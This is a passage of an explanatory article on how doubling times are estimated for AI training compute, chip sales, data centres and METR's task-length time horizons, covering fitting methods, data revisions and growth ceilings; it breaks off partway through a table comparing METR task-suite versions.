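# Doubling times in AI compute, capability, cost and use, and what they imply for the timing of change

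## What is a doubling time, and how is it estimated?

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double when it grows at a constant percentage rate. Researchers now estimate doubling times for many measures of artificial intelligence (AI), and the estimates vary widely. A 5 October 2026 entry in *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It reports that spending on these agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the rates outside developers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a leading language model. For the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips, it gives 1.7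 years, with a 90% range that extends to 2.3 years.

Most of these doubling times measure different things. One laboratory's spending on one kind of tool can double every month while the underlying chips take years to double in performance per dollar, and the two figures do not conflict. But estimates can also differ when they draw on the same data. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tracks the length of task that AI can complete. In April 2026 The Indian Express reported a doubling time of roughly seven months from METR's chart, and three to four months for the latest models. The two rates differ because the trend lines cover different sets of models.

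### From growth rate to doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Savings at a fixed rate of compound interest do this. Cash that someone adds to a drawer at $100 a month does not, and each doubling of the pile takes longer than the last. In symbols, exponential growth is

x(t) = x₀e^(kt),

where x₀ is the starting value, t is time and k is the growth rate. The quantity has doubled after a time T if e^(kT) = 2. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

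T = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k.

The starting value has dropped out, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Reports on AI seldom state k. They usually give either a yearly growth factor g, the number by which the quantity multiplies in twelve months, or orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If T is the doubling time in months, then T = 12 / log₂ g and g = 2^(12/T). Growth in orders of magnitude per year is log₁₀ g, or about 3.61 / T. Epoch AI states the growth of training compute in all three forms: a factor of 5 per year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

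| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 1.20 | 10 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 0.90 | 13 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 | 23 months |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 | 40 months |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | 80 months |

A one-month difference in doubling time matters much more at the fast end of the table than at the slow end. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold, and one that doubles every three months grows 4,096-fold. Over the same period, a quantity that doubles every 24 months grows 2.8-fold, and one that doubles every 23 months grows 3.0-fold.

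A quantity that grows by 400% a year is multiplied by five each year, not four, because the growth is added to the original amount. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate to estimate the doubling time in years works only for slow growth. At 400% a year, this rule gives 2.1 months, but the true doubling time is 5.2 months.

The same arithmetic gives a halving time for a falling price. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, which means it halved every 6.6 years. AI prices have fallen much faster, though unevenly. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score, which gives halving times between 3.8 months and 1.2 months.

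### Fitting a line to the logarithms

Real data never grow by exactly the same percentage each year, so estimating a doubling time means finding the constant growth rate that fits them best. The usual method is to take the logarithm of every value and fit a straight line. Logarithms turn equal multiples into equal distances, so exponential growth plots as a straight line. On a base-2 scale, every doubling is one step up, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000, so the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year. Twelve divided by the slope is the doubling time in months. The standard way to fit the line is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

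Take an invented series with the values 1, 3, 5 and 20 at yearly intervals.

| Year | Value | Base-2 logarithm | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.32 | 17.3 |

The value quadruples in the last year, which is two doublings in 12 months, or a doubling time of 6 months. Between the first and last points it grows twentyfold in 36 months. That is log₂ 20, or 4.32, doublings, so the doubling time is 36 / 4.32, or 8.3 months. The least-squares line through all four points has a slope of 1.37 doublings a year, which gives 8.8 months. Using only the middle year, when the value went from 3 to 5, gives 16 months.

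All of these answers are calculated correctly from the same four numbers, but they lead to quite different dates. Going from 20 to 1,000 takes a further 5.6 doublings, or just under three years if the doubling time is 6 months and a little over four if it is 8.8 months.

The better method depends on what caused the departures from the trend. Fitting a line assumes that they are temporary and that a lucky year doesn't affect the next. Farmer and Lafond argue that technology costs instead follow a random walk with drift, in which each year's change starts from the previous year's value, so the gain from a lucky year is permanent. If so, the best estimate of the rate is the average yearly change in the logarithm. The middle values cancel in that average, leaving the end-point figure of 8.3 months. Forecasts also start from the last observed value, 20, rather than from the 17.3 on the line. Farmer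 and Lafond tested the approach by using only earlier data to forecast the later history of 53 technologies, and the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Most published AI doubling times nonetheless come from fitted lines.

### Choices behind an estimate

The start date often matters more than the fitting method. Epoch AI fitted a line to chip performance per dollar over the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 49% a year. That average is a fair summary of the three years, but it doesn't describe any single year well. Epoch AI reports that growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, which implies a doubling time of about twelve years. Spending then shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

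A short window shows a real change sooner, but it has fewer data points to average out the noise. Some analysts handle this with a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted line may change its slope, and the one-month figure for coding-agent spending comes from fits of this kind. But a breakpoint can make noise look like a change in trend. Epoch AI notes some evidence of further slowing in the growth of chip sales since 2024, but says that it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

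Analysts must also decide which models to count. A line through record-setting models describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models of their day, while a line through every model also includes small and cheap systems. Definitions of the frontier need a rule for which models qualify. In its work on the length of training runs, Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it ranked among the five largest by training compute when its developer published it. *Trends in AI* likewise follows top-five language models and finds growth of 5 times a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) takes the most notable AI models of all kinds since 2010 and finds growth of 4.1 times a year. The doubling times are 5.2 and 5.9 months, a small difference that compounds to about seven times as much growth over ten years at the faster rate. The two studies differ in start date and in the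 models they include, so the gap does not prove that growth has sped up.

A doubling time can describe a stock, such as all the AI chips in existence at a date, or a flow, such as the chips sold in a quarter. If a flow has grown at a steady exponential rate for a long time, the stock grows at the same rate, but when the flow's growth rate changes, the stock's takes time to adjust. Suppose a firm ships 2, 12, 30 and 75 chips in four successive years, so that shipments grow sixfold and then 2.5-fold a year. The running total is 2, 14, 44 and 119, so the stock grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth. The AI industry seems to have followed a similar pattern. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold.

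Measuring ability also requires choosing a success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's chart, estimated the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) at which each model succeeds 50% of the time, and then the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The task lengths at 80% were four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days compared with 207. If both trends hold, models will reach any given task length at 80% success about 14 to 18 months after they reach it at 50%. The choice of success rate therefore had little effect on the speed of progress in these data, but it has a large effect on the date at which AI can do a particular job dependably.

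### What errors do to the slope

An error that multiplies every point by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. Suppose a faulty instrument produced the invented series, and the correct values are ten times larger: 10, 30, 50 and 200. Each logarithm rises by the same 3.32, so the line moves up but keeps its slope, and the fit still gives 8.8 months. The date when the series crosses a fixed threshold does change, by 3.32 doubling times, or 29 months.

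Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the position of any single model. If their test tasks happen to be easy for AI, that raises every model's position but has less effect on the slope.

An error in only the latest points changes the estimated doubling time. If the final value in the invented series should have been 10 instead of 20, the estimate from the last year rises from 6 months to 12, and the estimate from the fitted line rises from 8.8 months to 11.2. Points at the ends of a line affect its slope the most, and analysts know the newest points least well. Epoch AI stops its chip series at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete.

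Errors in the data for early models also change the slope of the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with estimated completion times, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They found that the estimates understated how long their hired programmers took, most of all on the easiest problems. This probably made early, weak models look less capable than they were, and progress since then look faster.

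The scale can also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that the plotted values have risen exponentially, but they argue that how much improvement a doubling represents depends on where it falls on the scale.

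### What a confidence interval covers

Most published intervals come from bootstrap resampling. The analyst draws a new dataset at random from the old one, allowing repeats, fits the line again, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting slopes gives the interval, which reflects only the variation in whatever was resampled. Kwa and colleagues resampled groups of tasks, single tasks and repeated attempts, and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business that extends METR's trend, resamples the models but not the tasks, so its bands don't show whether a different set of tasks would have given a different slope. Two intervals around the same trend can therefore cover different sources of uncertainty, which makes an overlap between them weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

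Neither procedure allows for a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about future dates to such changes and to doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work, and the interval accounts for neither. Farmer and Lafond, citing earlier research on forecasting, warn that ranges based on how closely a line fits past data tend to be too narrow.

The forecast range can be much wider if the series is treated as a random walk, in which each year's shock carries forward into later years. The invented series grew by 1.58, 0.74 and 2.00 doublings in successive years. Under a random walk, the central forecast three years on is 400, and the range of one standard error either way is about 130 to 1,200. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because three yearly changes are hardly enough to measure how much the changes vary.

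### Growth with a ceiling

Some quantities cannot keep doubling. The percentage of firms that use AI can never pass 100, and its true ceiling may be lower, because some firms will have no use for it. Shares like this tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve, whose growth at any moment is

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y is the current share, L the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is small next to L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly that of exponential growth. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

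Two hypothetical technologies each start with 1% of firms and an initial doubling time of one year, but adoption has a ceiling of 30% for one and 90% for the other. After two years, they would stand at 3.6% and 3.9%, while exponential growth would give 4%. No ordinary business survey could tell these figures apart. After eight years, the two technologies would stand at 27% and 67%, while exponential growth would give 256%, which is impossible.

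Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better surveys would not fully solve the problem. Early data provide plenty of information about k but almost none about L, because the ceiling has barely begun to slow growth. They construct curves that are exactly exponential up to half of their ceiling, for which even infinitely many perfect early measurements could not locate the ceiling. Early adopters may also behave differently from everyone else, in which case their behaviour carries no information about the rest. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar result for the plain logistic curve, where estimating the ceiling from early and middle data produced an extremely wide confidence region.

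In practice, S-curve forecasts also tend to predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to early data tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. For decades, forecasters of "peak oil" predicted an imminent decline in world production, but output kept rising.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped model to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's straight line keeps rising. The S-shaped model fits the past data more closely, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and the paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous. S-shaped fits tend to predict a turning point just ahead whether or not one is coming, so the curve alone is little reason to expect a plateau soon. The straight line doesn't rule out a later plateau, because a series with a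 distant ceiling would look just as straight today.

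## How fast is AI compute growing?

The growth of training compute has one of the longest published records of any AI trend. OpenAI published the first widely cited estimate in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI now estimates 5.2 months for leading language models. Related quantities, such as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter and the size of the largest data centre, double more slowly. Almost all of these figures are estimates, because the companies that train the largest models seldom publish how much compute they use.

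### Estimating what developers don't publish

Analysts count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. One way to estimate the total starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so

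training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10²³ that Epoch AI lists in its table of notable models.

Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using the full parameter count would give an estimate 18 times as high.

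The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of their theoretical peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1-405B model to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also took about 31 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵, about 16% more.

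Analysts have much less information about closed models. OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4. Unconfirmed reports in 2023 described about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed, which gives a total close to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's table. If the chip count, running time and speed are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about two. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 3.4.

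Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models, which learn partly by generating many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the ones that succeed. Developers rarely disclose how many attempts they ran. Generating a token also takes about two operations per parameter, compared with about six for training on one.

If a model's compute estimate is off by a factor of two, the error equals one doubling, or about five months of growth. Across several hundred models, such errors mostly cancel if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, which Epoch AI assumes. That assumption is safer for models from 2015, when researchers routinely published their methods, than for recent closed models. Consistently overestimating or underestimating the compute of recent models would skew the estimated growth rate.

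### From 3.4 months to 5.2

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. The sample had only 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate (original text, reproduced by AI Impacts). A year later, OpenAI added ten older papers and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

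In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, now the director of Epoch AI, and several colleagues repeated the exercise with 123 systems. They included a system if its publication was important or had many citations, or if it set a record on a common benchmark, regardless of how much compute it used. They found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards, and every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022.

The sample, the selection rule and the period had all changed. Epoch AI's current table shows the effect of the period. The rows below list a few large models from that table, starting with AlexNet, and each of the last four was the largest in the table when it appeared.

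| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| GNMT (Google's translation system) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.9 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 months |

Doubling times calculated from pairs of models are noisy, but the early growth was too fast to be explained by noise alone. Until 2016, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about as fast as OpenAI reported. From then until 2020, it grew at less than half that rate. OpenAI's data series ended before most of those slower years.

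OpenAI's compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the last point in its trend, may also have been too high. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 200 times the 6.5 × 10²⁰ that Epoch AI now lists. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, so the two figures may differ in whether they count the computation that produced those games. The doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months using Epoch AI's figure and 3.3 months using OpenAI's.

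Extrapolating the 2018 rate would have given a very poor forecast. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 40,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Estimates since 2022 have been much more stable. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models published since 2010 and reports a headline growth rate of 4.4 times a year, a doubling every 5.6 months, although its regression table gives 4.7 times a year, or 5.4 months, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 times. The models scatter widely around that line. Falcon-180B, a language model, used about 70 million times as much compute as Swift, a drone-racing system, though the two came out a week apart in 2023.

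The 5.2-month doubling time comes from the narrower sample of top-five language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for their growth, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. The estimate of about six months for all notable models falls inside that interval, so there is little reason to think the difference between the two figures shows an acceleration.

### Chips, supercomputers and data centres

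Epoch AI also publishes growth rates for the hardware behind these training runs.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5 | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 | 7 months | Since August 2024 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | Since 2024 |
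| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | Since 2023 |

The data-centre figure is based on ten record-holders, each the largest data centre of its time. Epoch AI estimates the size of each site from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expresses its computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. The record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. To test how much errors in these estimates could affect the growth rate, Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and opening dates 1,000 times and refitted the trend line each time. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling times of 10 months and 5.1 months. This range is too wide to show that the largest data centre is growing faster than chip sales.

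The record for the largest AI site also rises in steps. Epoch AI credits the current record to Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The June analysis projected that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site should then reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If both estimates hold, the record will double about every 11 months between November 2026 and Hyperion's completion. However, Epoch AI regards this as a return to trend after a pause, and future opening dates are the least certain part of the data.

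The supercomputer series measures single computing systems. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore rose by roughly a third each year.

Across all chips sold, performance per dollar has grown somewhat faster, at 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the amount spent on them, so the most widely sold chips count most. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, which could make the rate sensitive to the starting date, but a comparison of two Nvidia chips over a much longer period also gives 49% a year. The GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar that the P100 did in 2016.

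Both comparisons use peak speeds from specification sheets, but software, memory or network limits can keep real workloads well below those speeds. The prices are also not fully comparable, because Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay manufacturers for their own chips, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

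### Why seven months became nine

On 9 January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. On 29 October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, put the doubling time of new capacity at 9 months. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that growth had slowed during 2026.

The January and October figures both measure growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, though they are worded differently. In January, Epoch AI fitted a line to quarterly sales since early 2022 and estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October figure of 2.5 times a year covers only the period since 2024. It falls outside the January interval, which did not allow for a change in trend partway through.

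The January data already contained such a change. Nvidia accounts for most of the total, and its estimated sales in that dataset grew as follows.

| Quarter | Nvidia sales (H100-equivalents) | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | – |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | – |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8 times |
| Q4 2024 | 1,240,000 | 2.8 times |

Nvidia's sales grew by an average of 3.1 times a year between the second quarter of 2022 and the end of 2024, but that average doesn't describe 2023 or 2024 well. Sales hardly grew in the second half of 2022, jumped when Nvidia began shipping the H100 in volume, and then grew more slowly. Including Google's chips changes the growth factors for 2023 and 2024 only slightly, to 5.9 and 2.9.

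Nvidia's revenue growth also slowed, from 3.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists computing revenue of $11.3 billion for the financial year ending in January 2023, $38.9 billion for the next year and $102.3 billion for the one after. This suggests that the pattern does not come solely from how Epoch AI estimates chip numbers, which it infers from revenue and prices.

The January figure is also a little higher because the data cover more companies in later years. The series includes Nvidia's sales from early 2022 and Google's from late that year, but those of AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. By then these three supplied about a quarter of the computing power in the quarterly table, so adding them accounts for part of the rise in the fitted line. A rough calculation suggests that this raised the fitted growth rate from about 3.0 to 3.3 times a year. Starting the series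 in 2024 avoids this effect.

Known corrections to the data had a smaller effect. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two in early 2026. In January, a new model of Google's production raised the estimated computing power of its chips by 36%. This probably made recent growth look faster, because the increase reflected a faster move to advanced chips. In March, Epoch used information from Amazon to cut the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. That removed roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of the total of more than 15 million given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A correction to the final quarter alone would have had to cut that quarter's figure by more than 40% to bring growth down from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year over two years.

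Most of the revision therefore comes from measuring growth over a different period. Growth slowed sharply around the beginning of 2024, two years before Epoch AI published the 7-month figure, and the evidence that it has slowed further since then is weak. Epoch AI reported on 18 November that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, close to the October rate. Nvidia's sales up to July 2026 included no revenue from Rubin, its next generation of chips, which had only just begun shipping. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, their supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The series spans less than three years, so a few quarters like that could shift the estimate again.

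A doubling time of nine months is the better starting point for projections from 2026 onwards, because the January average includes a surge that has ended. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow about 16-fold at that rate (2.5 times a year) and about 36-fold at 3.3 times a year.

These are estimates of chips sold, and some time passes before buyers install them. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects the effect to be small while sales are growing this quickly.

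### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Training compute can grow faster than the total computing power of chips sold because developers can change how they use the chips. Epoch AI attributes the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to running more chips in parallel, using better chips and training for longer.

Data on AI supercomputers give a rough idea of how much of the growth in training compute comes from more chips and how much from better ones. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of Epoch AI's study, reports that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year. Total performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so performance per chip must also have grown about 1.6-fold. Since training compute grew fivefold a year, a factor of two is left for longer runs and everything else. Measured in doublings, more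 chips account for about 29% of the growth, better chips for 28% and the remainder for 43%.

Longer runs probably explain only part of that remainder. If run length had doubled every year, a one-month run in 2020 would have become a 32-month run by 2025. Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, needed the equivalent of about 80 days on the roughly 16,000 chips Meta used. Developers may also have got more out of each chip, switched to faster, less precise arithmetic, or given a larger share of a system to a single run. Some of the remainder comes from comparing different samples, since the owners of the largest supercomputers do not always train the largest language models. For notable models of all kinds, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives growth of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, which would put the unexplained factor between 1.6 and 2.

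The growth in training compute can also be split into higher spending and better chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, very close to the observed growth in training compute. The two rates cover different periods, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that about three quarters of the growth came from larger budgets.

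Across all AI chip purchases, better chips contributed more than extra spending to the growth of new computing power in 2025, a reversal from 2024. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips roughly tripled in 2024, while performance per dollar rose by 23%. In 2025 spending grew by about 60% and performance per dollar by 91%, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Had Blackwell arrived a year later, new computing power would probably have grown much more slowly in 2025.

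### The missing models of 2026

Evidence on training compute is scarcest for the newest models. Epoch AI's table of notable models runs to September 2025. It includes GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary from July 2026 or later. The leading closed models of 2026 have few or no public estimates, so the fivefold growth rate mostly describes the years up to 2025.

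GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was more capable. OpenAI seems to have gained more by giving a smaller model extra training on reasoning problems than by enlarging the initial training on text. The series ranks models by how much compute they used, so a very capable model that used less can fall outside the top five and not affect the trend. The 5.2-month doubling time describes the largest training runs, which no longer always produce the best models. It also leaves out improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

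If the trend has continued from Grok 4, the largest training run of November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 has enough hardware for a run of that size. Its 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, if its owner devoted the whole site to one model. However, SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies, and running finished models for customers also takes up chips. A developer could have trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute without outsiders being able to confirm it, but the largest runs may also have fallen well below the trend.

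## How fast is the length of task AI can complete growing?

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In METR's data, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days in January 2026, and press reports on an update of 20 November 2026 give about 3.6 months. Re-analysis has changed the estimated growth rate less than the estimated horizons of individual models.

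### From tasks to a horizon

Since January 2026 METR's test suite has contained 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST and 66 from a set of very short software tasks called SWAA. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems such as making a program run faster. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Every task is self-contained, with a result that a computer can score.

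METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

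Each model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. It works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results of each model separately:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

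horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These values imply a success curve with a slope (β) of about 0.58, which predicts success on 71% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 33% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. The model could therefore complete some very long tasks while failing many short ones.

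To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood, which is higher the more probable the curve makes the observed results:

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, and w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore has a combined weight of 4, which stops one type of problem from dominating the result.

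Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons plotted against their release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

### Human time, not running time

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, though people often think it means an AI system can work unattended for that long. When an AI agent succeeds at a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write code in one go. An agent can also run for days without completing anything difficult.

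METR also doesn't count a large batch of easy jobs as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would have helped only with the mixed third.

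The human times come from people who had never seen the project. An employee who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for such experts. A two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, so even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a typical day's work.

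### Doubling times by period and version

METR has published two main versions of its estimates. Kwa and colleagues introduced the first in March 2025, and METR added models to it through that year. In January 2026 METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, with a larger task suite and new testing software. The table below gives the doubling times for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

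| Models released | Version | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original paper | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original suite | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 196.5 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 |
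| Since 2024 | Original suite | 109 days | 10 |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 |

The choice of period matters most: within *Time Horizon 1.1* alone, the doubling time ranges from 196.5 days to 89.

The full-series figure barely changed in the January revision, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems because METR did not retest the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It reused their earlier horizons, so the original and revised trend lines start from the same points.

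METR's revision of its task suite shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, altered 53 and added 73, which left 102 tasks unchanged in a suite of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The revision affected some models more than others.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
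|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
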